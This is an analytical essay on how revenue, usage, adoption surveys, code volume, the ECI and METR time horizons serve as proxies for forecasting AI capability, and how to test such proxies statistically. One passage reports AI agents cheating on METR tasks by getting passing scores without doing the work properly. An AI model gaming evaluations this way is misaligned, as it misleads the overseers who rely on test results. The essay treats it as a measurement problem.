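A developer can lower a model's log-perplexity or raise its benchmark scores without making it more useful, but it is harder to raise revenue that way. Customers try a model on their own work, including the long, messy tasks that benchmark designers leave out, and many stop paying if it doesn't help. Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because he thinks it is the hardest to game. He accepts that prices can differ from the value of the work, but expects competition from open models to make prices too low more often than too high. Unlike the ECI, revenue has a true zero, but a company with twice the revenue doesn't necessarily have models twice as capable.

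### The revenue method

The AI Futures Project used revenue in its August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The target is the arrival of an automated coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. The forecasters found that the leading developer's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points:

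future revenue = present revenue × 10^(gain in ECI points ÷ 15)

They guess how much revenue the leading company will have when an automated coder arrives, use the formula to find the matching ECI score, and work out when models will reach that score. In this formula, revenue depends on capability rather than on the date, so a slowdown in data-centre construction would also slow the forecast growth in revenue.

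The forecasters put the ECI at 161 and rising by 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth under the link they measured. Anthropic's revenue had grown at about that rate for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow soon and assumed that revenue would multiply by 5 to 7 each year. If the ECI still rises by 15 points a year, a tenfold increase in revenue would correspond to a gain of 18 to 21 points. They therefore assume that the link will soon weaken, and they used judgement to decide by how much.

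Anthropic's run rate (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that an automated coder arrives when the leading company's run rate reaches $1 trillion. Revenue would have to grow 12.3-fold, which would take 1.4 years at sixfold annual growth, until around March 2028. Raising the threshold to $3 trillion would delay the date by only seven months.

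Anthropic's revenue has already grown more slowly than 5 to 7 times a year. Fortune (2026) put its run rate at $47 billion in May, and growth in that range would have brought it to $92 billion to $106 billion by the end of October. The actual figure corresponds to growth of about 3.7 times a year, which would delay the trillion-dollar date to autumn 2028.

The forecasters give more weight to another method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because they find it hard to say what level of revenue would correspond to an automated coder. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, was struck that the methods based on revenue, time horizons and programmer speed-ups gave almost the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the group chose the parameters for all three methods, and acknowledges that it may have subconsciously favoured its existing views.

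### Users, usage and price

A company's revenue from selling access to its models is the product of three quantities:

revenue = users × usage per user × price per unit of usage

Revenue, users and usage can each change while the models stay the same. Of the other factors that affect them, price has changed the most. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions had been falling 40-fold a year, and that prices for other tasks and levels of performance had been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. At the 40-fold rate, a customer who needs only GPT-4's performance on such questions could pay a fortieth as much after a year. The developer's revenue from this work would fall unless usage grew 40-fold, even though the models could do the work as well as before.

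Developers also cut prices to win customers. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), OpenAI priced GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine tasks such as invoice processing, 50% below two other models in its range. If a customer switches to Terra from one of those models, OpenAI earns the same revenue only if the customer's usage doubles. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) describes "aggressive price cuts" in the same year. If average prices fell during the third quarter, usage grew by more than revenue, which rose nearly 50%.

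With subscriptions, usage can change while revenue stays the same. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in November 2026, a billing error undercounted subscribers' usage against their limits, so for a while they could do considerably more work for the same fee. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that after the correction they would reach their limits 40% faster on the larger model.

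The number of paying users depends on habit and sales as well as quality. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users. If that share rose to 10%, OpenAI would have 18% more subscribers with the same models and number of users. OpenAI also began showing advertisements in February 2026, which bring in revenue from people who don't pay for ChatGPT.

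Businesses often start small and then extend a tool to more teams. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), on the company's filing for its stock market listing, reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 12.3-fold over that year, so existing customers account for nearly three-quarters of the later figure if the two numbers cover comparable periods. Better models probably caused much of this growth, but customers gradually finding more uses for the models they already had would also raise spending. Regulation can hold spending back regardless of capability. For example, a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company won't buy a model for that work, however good the model is.

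Some customers pay for a model in order to copy it. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue to customers who broke its terms, probably including developers who trained their own models on Claude's answers. That comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion for the first nine months.

### Supply limits and market share

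A company can't sell more usage than its chips can provide. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has given its annualised revenue as $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and just over $20 billion in 2025. Its computing capacity grew at almost the same rate over that period, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, so revenue stayed close to $10 billion per gigawatt. This pattern would appear whether the company was selling all the capacity it could get or renting capacity in proportion to demand.

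Anthropic's accounts offer clearer evidence of a compute shortage. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company secured $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term commitments, which cost much more than multiyear contracts. A company with spare chips would be unlikely to pay that premium. When compute is scarce, revenue growth depends partly on when data centres open.

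The industry's combined revenue can accelerate even when no company is growing faster than before, because the fastest-growing companies come to make up more of the total. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. If both keep to those rates, their combined revenue grows about 5-fold a year when Anthropic has a quarter of it and nearly 7-fold when Anthropic has half.

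Todd wanted to know whether Anthropic would keep growing faster than OpenAI once it was the larger company. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% and OpenAI's by nearly 50%. Their combined revenue grew at an annualised rate of about 4.8 times, almost the same as in 2025. One quarter isn't enough to establish a trend, but the revenue figures no longer showed the acceleration of early 2026.

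### What the run rates show

The two companies' run rates since 2024 come from company statements, press reports and Anthropic's filing:

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | About $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | Just over $20 billion | About $9 billion |
| May 2026 | – | $47 billion |
| End of September 2026 | About $50 billion | $71 billion |
| End of October 2026 | – | $81 billion |
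| End of November 2026 | $50 billion | – |

These figures provide a rough test of the AI Futures Project's formula. OpenAI's ECI score rose by about 12 points between GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. At the formula's 15 points per tenfold increase in revenue, OpenAI's run rate should have grown from $20 billion to about $130 billion. It reached $50 billion, a slope of about 31 points per tenfold increase. Anthropic's run rate grew nearly eightfold over the same nine months, although its best public model in September scored two points below Astra. Using whichever company has the most revenue means switching from OpenAI to Anthropic during that period, and gives a slope of about 22 points.

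A company's revenue depends on how its models compare with its competitors', whereas forecasters want to know how capable the best models are. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. METR's assessment of the same months found that Anthropic was improving its models faster than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to several causes, including customers' dislike of some Claude models, strong competition from Astra and problems with Claude Fable's data retention terms. He also mentions claims that usage is seasonally weak in the third quarter. None of these would mean that the best models had stopped improving.

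OpenAI's figures show the same problem. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two highest-scoring models on the ECI, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes its launch as lacklustre. OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier, and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. GPT-6.2 had been on sale for only two weeks by then, so the November figure is a weak test of its eventual revenue, but the formula cannot predict two flat months.

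Errors in the figures can also be larger than the changes a forecaster is looking for. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. OpenAI told investors that month that its run rate was about $50 billion. Anyone who compared the September report with the November figure would have concluded that OpenAI had lost more than a quarter of its revenue.

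Anthropic and OpenAI measure revenue differently. According to the Russian report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 and OpenAI might record $80.

Run rates also magnify short-term changes. As Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, explains, Anthropic uses this formula:

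run rate = 13 × usage fees over the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

The run rate of $71 billion at the end of September was only 5% above four times the third quarter's revenue, although it describes a period about a month later on average. In October the run rate rose by 14%. Over a year, monthly growth of 5% would multiply revenue by 1.8, and monthly growth of 14% would multiply it by 4.8. OpenAI's advertising figure is based on an even shorter period. Friar said that advertising reached an annualised $3 billion on Cyber Monday, a single day of heavy shopping, and warned against overselling the number.

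### Adoption surveys

Surveys measure how many firms use AI, which avoids the problem of prices. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether a firm had used AI in producing goods or services. It then asked about use in any business function, and the share that said yes rose from about 10% to about 18%.

This reflects a change in the survey question. A shop that used a chatbot to write job advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one without changing what it did. A forecaster who joined the two series would see adoption nearly double within weeks. On the new question alone, adoption rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, or about half a percentage point a month. To link the two series, researchers would need answers to both questions from the same firms at the same time.

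Even a consistent survey question doesn't measure how much firms use AI. A company that uses AI to write one letter every two weeks counts the same as one that has rebuilt its software department around AI agents. Anthropic's growth among existing customers would hardly appear in the Census series, because a firm that already answered yes still counts only once when it spends nine times as much.

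### Lines of code and finished software

AI companies often report the share of their own code that AI writes, but they define it differently. Google's engineers reported in June 2024 that AI was completing half of the characters in the company's code. Four months later, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. The later figure does not show that AI use fell, because the June figure covered only characters that programmers typed or accepted from an autocomplete tool, not pasted text.

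Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026. This share can't rise much further, so, like a saturated benchmark, it will soon stop distinguishing better models from worse ones. It is also a weak measure of the code's value. Mint reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If people still wrote nearly 10% of that, the average engineer would personally be writing about 4.5 times as much code a day as they contributed in total in 2024. More likely, the two figures count different things, or the volume of code has become a poor measure of work. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, a much smaller increase than the 45-fold rise in code.

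Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap outside the AI companies. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, each unit of coding activity led to less than half as many releases as before. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and test the product, and writing code faster doesn't speed up these steps.

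Coding activity may therefore be a reasonable guide to how much programming AI can do, while software releases are a better guide to its economic effect. A forecaster who judged coding ability by releases would mistake a delay in code review for a limit of the model.

### METR's developer trial

METR tried to measure how AI affects programmers' speed. In its first trial, published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed it had made them 20% faster.

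METR began a larger trial that August. By early 2026, it estimated that AI reduced the time for a task by 18% among developers from the first trial and by 4% among new recruits, but both margins of error were wide enough to include no effect. METR thought both figures were probably too low, because the developers who benefited most from AI were avoiding the experiment. Some refused to join because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others. Tasks also became difficult to time, since a developer can work on something else while an agent runs.

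If developers withhold tasks on which AI helps, a trial can measure a smaller time saving even as AI improves. If 100 tasks each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for 50 of them but doesn't change the rest, it saves 25 hours, or 25%. If developers withhold 40 of the tasks on which AI helps, the remaining 60 take 60 hours by hand and 55 with AI, a saving of about 8%. If a better model cuts the time for the same 50 tasks by three-quarters and developers withhold 48 of them, the true saving rises to 37.5%, but the measured saving falls to about 3%.

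This matters for forecasts because the AI Futures Project's preferred method starts from the present speed-up. In its simple version, the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and an automated coder arrives when programmers work 20 times as fast:

months = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ (present speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimate of a twofold speed-up gives 21 months. METR's lower figure, a speed-up of 1.04 from a trial, gives 44 months, and the average speed-up of 4 from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff gives 13 months. The trial underestimates the speed-up because of who took part. The survey probably overestimates it, since METR's first trial showed that developers can be badly wrong about their own speed. The correct starting speed-up may be anywhere between 1.04 and 4.

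### Delays between capability and use

Firms need time to test a model, buy access, train staff and reorganise work, so today's revenue partly reflects the models of months or years ago. If models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue could keep growing for years as more firms adopted them. A forecaster relying on revenue would then mistake wider adoption of existing models for progress in capability.

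As with chips waiting to be installed, a change in the delay between model progress and revenue distorts growth, and the delay may shorten as firms get used to buying AI. If it fell from twelve months to six over a year, revenue would catch up with 18 months of progress in 12 months. At 15 ECI points a year, that is 22.5 points, so the AI Futures Project's formula would predict 32-fold revenue growth instead of 10-fold, even though models had improved at their usual pace.

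Revenue also may not reflect capability that already exists, because developers test new models before releasing them and may restrict a model they consider dangerous or keep it for their own research. Anthropic's staff were rating Claude Mythos Preview before its full release. Todd reports that one of 18 researchers surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. The internal Anthropic model of November 2026, which outscored Fable 5.2, likewise contributed little to revenue, however much it helped with the company's own work. The AI Futures Project now estimates separately how much public and internal models speed up AI research.

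The gap is a particular problem for the revenue method. An automated coder would be most valuable to the company that built it, which might use its scarce chips for research instead of renting them to customers. The company's revenue could then stop growing right at the time of the event the forecaster is trying to predict.

### Forecasts that deployment data can inform

Revenue is most useful for predicting whether developers can pay for more compute. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The commitments after the first year average about $117 billion a year. October's run rate of $81 billion would cover the first year's commitments, with little left for salaries and other costs, but would not cover the later ones. A long pause in growth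 would therefore make planned data centres harder to finance, and the compute projections behind many capability forecasts would be less likely to be met.

Cloud companies' sales are less informative for this purpose. Ehsan points out that some of the money Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic comes back to them as payments for cloud computing, so part of the demand for their cloud services may depend on their own investment.

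Economic forecasters can also use deployment data to see which industries buy AI, how quickly spending spreads and whether extra activity leads to more finished products. Anthropic and OpenAI together had a revenue run rate of about $131 billion in autumn 2026, roughly 0.1% of the $118 trillion that Mint gives for world GDP. Revenue understates what users gain, since more than nine in ten weekly ChatGPT users pay nothing. At sixfold growth a year, the two companies' revenue would equal today's world GDP in less than four years, so growth has to slow well before then, however capable the models become.

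Revenue is a poor guide to when a particular ability emerges or how much AI speeds up research. When the AI Futures Project scored its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, leading developers' revenue was at 80% of the predicted level, but the speed-up from AI was at only 17%, according to figures quoted in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. Revenue later passed the prediction. The link between revenue and ability is weakest for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into networks, because a developer that finds them in a new model may decide not to sell it.

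## Errors in the measure of capability itself

Forecasters judge revenue, compute and log-perplexity by comparing them with a capability score, usually the ECI or METR's time horizon, but these scores have errors too. If a score drifts upwards without a matching gain in ability, capability will seem to rise faster with the proxy than it does. A similar instrument change made China look brighter in 2010, when a more sensitive satellite was used. With compute growing 4.6-fold a year, a drift of 2 ECI points a year would add 3 points to the apparent gain from each tenfold increase in compute. For models without reasoning, that gain is only about 9 points.

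### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. It then assumes:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 12%. Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or α, so the researchers estimated them all at once, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores closest to 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

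These scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling both while halving the steepness, α. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its steepness to 1. The ECI's units are just as arbitrary, so readers can interpret a 10-point gain only by comparing it with one they know, such as the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

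Because Epoch AI estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, a new result can change the scores of old models that nobody has retested. The newest benchmarks are the most likely source of such revisions. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a test, the scores contain little information about its difficulty, and according to the paper, its difficulty estimates for such tests are probably somewhat too high. Suppose a new test has an estimated difficulty of 3.0, and a model scores 50% on it, which implies a capability of 3.0. If later results lower the difficulty to 2.8, the same 50% implies a capability of 2.8. That drop equals more than four months of progress at the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year, even though the model hasn't changed. In practice, the model's scores on other benchmarks would limit the revision. A forecaster who adds new ECI scores to an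 old table is mixing two scales, which downloading the whole series again would avoid.

Saturated benchmarks cause errors at the top of the scale. With α at 2, a rise in score from 50% to 52% corresponds to 0.04 units, or about a month of progress, while a rise from 95% to 97% corresponds to 0.27 units, or six months. The formula also assumes that a good enough model would score 100%, which is impossible if the answer key contains mistakes. Two faulty questions in a hundred can lower the estimates for the best models by half a year of progress while barely changing those for weaker ones.

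The choice of benchmarks also matters, because one number can't describe models with different strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. If Epoch AI added more coding tests, Anthropic's models would probably rise relative to Google's.

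### The laboratories' own versions

Anthropic's AECI includes models that Anthropic has not released, so it can show progress before the public ECI does. For forecasters, this is the main difference between the two indices. thezvi argues that the public models alone could be read as one jump at Mythos with no lasting acceleration, and that the internal models rule this reading out, but outsiders can't test those models. Points on the two indices also aren't interchangeable, because each index depends on the models and benchmarks used to build it.

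OpenAI also has a version. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the best models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch AI's since late 2024. The different starting dates may explain some of the gap, but a forecaster who used OpenAI's figure with Epoch AI's compute data would get a slope 17% steeper than with Epoch AI's own figure.

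### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is measured in hours of human work, which are easier to interpret than index points. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR times people who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For the others, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

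Each AI agent attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to task length, which can be written as:

success rate = 1 ÷ [1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^s]

The exponent s determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives 80%, and it equals the 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/s).

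An agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
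|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by 6%, although both figures come from the same test results. Opus 4.6's success rate falls more slowly than GPT-5.2's as tasks get longer. METR finds that the two horizons have followed very similar trends over the years, and the confidence intervals are wide enough for this difference to be noise. Still, a forecaster using only those few months of data would have reached very different conclusions about the pace of progress depending on which horizon they chose.

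The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. METR's times also leave out people who tried and failed, and taking them into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected, because multiplying every task length by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length. For example, if METR gave its longest tasks to its fastest workers, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the horizon would appear to grow more slowly than it does. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR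 for the data.

### Horizons beyond 16 hours

METR has revised its measurements twice in 2026. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

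METR's task suite has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable for this reason. Above that level, the estimate depends on a few results and on the shape of the fitted curve.

Cheating, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task properly, makes time-horizon estimates more uncertain. METR checks for such runs, and its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how it scored them. Counting them as successes may overstate the model's ability, while counting them as failures may understate it, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly. The gap is larger when the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. On a curve as flat as that of Opus 4.6, raising the success rate at one task length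 from 50% to 70% multiplies the horizon by about four.

METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. Models did worse where success required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

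The added tasks address a criticism from 2025, when Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out that METR's tasks were much tidier than real work. METR had rated the longer ones for messiness from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

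AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at work that their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported results from January to July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI also grouped tasks by how long a person would need to do them. People had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

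OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports that between March and October, the share of tasks agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

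The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used these data to argue that forecasters greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google DeepMind, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini Argon. Estimates based on the ECI are about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. These estimates are projections rather than METR measurements, based on his rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points.

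Naam's figure of 16 minutes is higher than the one OpenAI's data give directly because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and for failures of the agents' tools. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent that completes 72% of all requests completes 80% of the possible ones, so the task length at which it scores 72% is its true 80% horizon. Naam says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

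A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. METR's curve can be fitted to OpenAI's two published success rates for each month, taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale as the task length:

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| October 2026, if a tenth of requests are impossible | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |

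The adjustment lengthens the 80% horizon by about 60%, far too little to close a 33-fold gap. The second row gives 16 minutes without any adjustment, whereas Naam reached that figure only with one. Agents at OpenAI therefore probably fail at short tasks more often than a smooth curve fitted to longer tasks predicts. This would happen if some requests were impossible regardless of length.

### Why the companies' figures are lower

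Familiarity with the project probably explains much of the gap. METR's contractors have never seen the project, while an OpenAI researcher knows the code and the purpose of the task. Naam cites an estimate that an expert can be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. If OpenAI's task lengths refer to such experts, its 16 minutes could correspond to as much as 160 minutes on METR's scale. That would cut OpenAI's gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold and Google's from 41-fold to 4.1-fold. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours.

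METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers a computer can check, whereas a researcher may reject code that passes every test because it is hard to maintain. METR has found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The drop reflects a real limit on what agents can do, so a forecaster predicting their usefulness shouldn't adjust for it.

Task selection could bias the companies' figures in either direction. The success rate understates ability if researchers do the easy tasks themselves and give agents the awkward ones, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks agents handle well and delegate those. The mix of tasks can also change over time. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better models and better choices about delegation could both explain OpenAI's improvement. OpenAI's September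 report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which could have hidden some of the progress.

### A gap in level or in growth

If real-work horizons are always a fixed fraction of METR's, the gap delays a forecast by a fixed amount. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, agents would reach any given horizon at work about 20 months later than METR's trend implies. METR found similar exponential trends at very different levels for other kinds of task, which gives this assumption some support.

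A difference in growth rates would matter much more. The horizon has to double 7.2 times to get from 16 minutes to a 40-hour working week. That takes two years and five months if it doubles every four months, and nearly five years if it doubles every eight. Naam argues that growth is slower in practice. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

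The answer again depends on which success rate is used. In the rough fit to OpenAI's figures, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold between March and October, a doubling time of five months, which is close to METR's recent trend. The 80% horizon grew by only 30%, a doubling time of about 19 months. But the 80% horizons are far shorter than two hours, the minimum task length in the data used for the fit. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time under eight months. Success rates on shorter tasks would give a more reliable answer, though Naam's comparison covers only four months, during which the work that researchers delegated may have changed.

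There is good evidence that METR-style horizons overstate the length of task that agents can reliably do at work, and much weaker evidence that the gap is widening. Forecasters can already correct for the overstatement by adding a delay, but correcting for a widening gap would require a longer series of measurements on a stable set of tasks.

### Measures with different weaknesses

The ECI and the time horizon support each other less than their close agreement suggests. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. However, both measures rely mainly on tasks that a computer can grade, and developers can train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning. Both could therefore rise faster than ability at work that is hard to check, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

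A forecaster testing whether compute still tracks capability should include at least one measure whose errors have different causes from the ECI's. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, in which Hong found that no model met the employee standard, cover few tasks but include some that need human judgement. OpenAI's internal success rates cover much more real work, and their errors come from the choice of tasks and from the classifier. If the slope against compute changed only on the ECI, an error in the index would be the first explanation to check. A similar change on all three measures would be hard to explain unless the relationship between compute and capability had changed.

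The measures also have to be independent of each other. Naam cites a chart in which Todd estimates that the best models can complete tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived those hours from AECI scores, so any error in AECI also affects his estimate.

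## How to test whether a proxy still holds

Training compute and the ECI have both risen steadily since GPT-4, so they would correlate strongly even if neither affected the other. Any other quantity that grew steadily over the same period would also correlate with the ECI. Suppose a company's water bill grew by 10% a year while the record ECI score rose by 14 points a year. Plotting the scores against the logarithm of the bill would give a nearly straight line, with a slope of about 340 ECI points for each tenfold increase in the bill.

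Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how easily this happens. They generated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. A standard test with a 5% false alarm rate should have found a relationship in about 5% of the pairs, but it did so in 76%. When they used five unrelated series to explain a sixth, the test found a relationship 96% of the time, and the five series appeared to explain 59% of the sixth's variation on average.

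The test fails because it treats each deviation from the fitted line as independent evidence. In a random walk, a value above the line is usually followed by another above the line, so 50 observations contain far less information than 50 independent ones. Statisticians have known about this problem since at least 1926, according to Whelan's *Spurious Regressions and Cointegration*.

### Removing the shared trend

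The simplest remedy is differencing, which means comparing changes instead of levels:

change in capability = c + b × change in log(proxy) + error

The constant c absorbs any steady rise unrelated to the proxy, so b is positive only if capability rises faster than usual in the periods when the proxy does. In Granger and Newbold's experiment, differencing cut false findings from 76 in 100 to 8. They also cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and one category of spending from 1947 to 1962. Its adjusted R² was 0.99 in levels but −0.03 in changes, which means the two series explained almost none of the change in consumption.

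Differencing makes noise worse, though. If the measurement error in each ECI score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in the change between two scores has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, while a quarter's progress is only 3.5 points. Differencing can also miss delayed effects, since chips bought this quarter may train a model released next year. Granger and Newbold don't think differencing solves every problem, and suggest fitting both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

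A cointegration test uses the levels of the series, so it keeps information that differencing discards. Two wandering series are cointegrated if some combination of them does not wander. If capability really follows a + b × log(compute), then after a model scores 5 points above the line, later models should fall back towards it. To test this, a forecaster fits the line and checks whether the errors keep returning to zero. The test needs stricter thresholds than usual because fitting the line has already made the errors as small as possible.

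A dozen record-setting models are too few for a convincing answer. A lasting change in the slope can also look like a lack of cointegration, because the errors drift away from zero after the change. Conversely, Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, warn that tests for a break can reject a stable link when the series were never cointegrated, so they advise using the two kinds of test together.

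### Comparing compute with the calendar

A model's release date alone predicts its capability fairly well, because compute, data and methods have all improved over time. A proxy is worth tracking only if it predicts capability better than the release date does.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They split the models into four batches by release date, fitted each method to the earlier batches and predicted the next one. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly. Others first predicted general ability, measured by either an Elo rating based on which answers people preferred or a single score combining several benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, which are those that no earlier model had beaten or, for methods based on compute,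 that no model with less compute had beaten.

| Route to the benchmark score | Error using training compute | Error using release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
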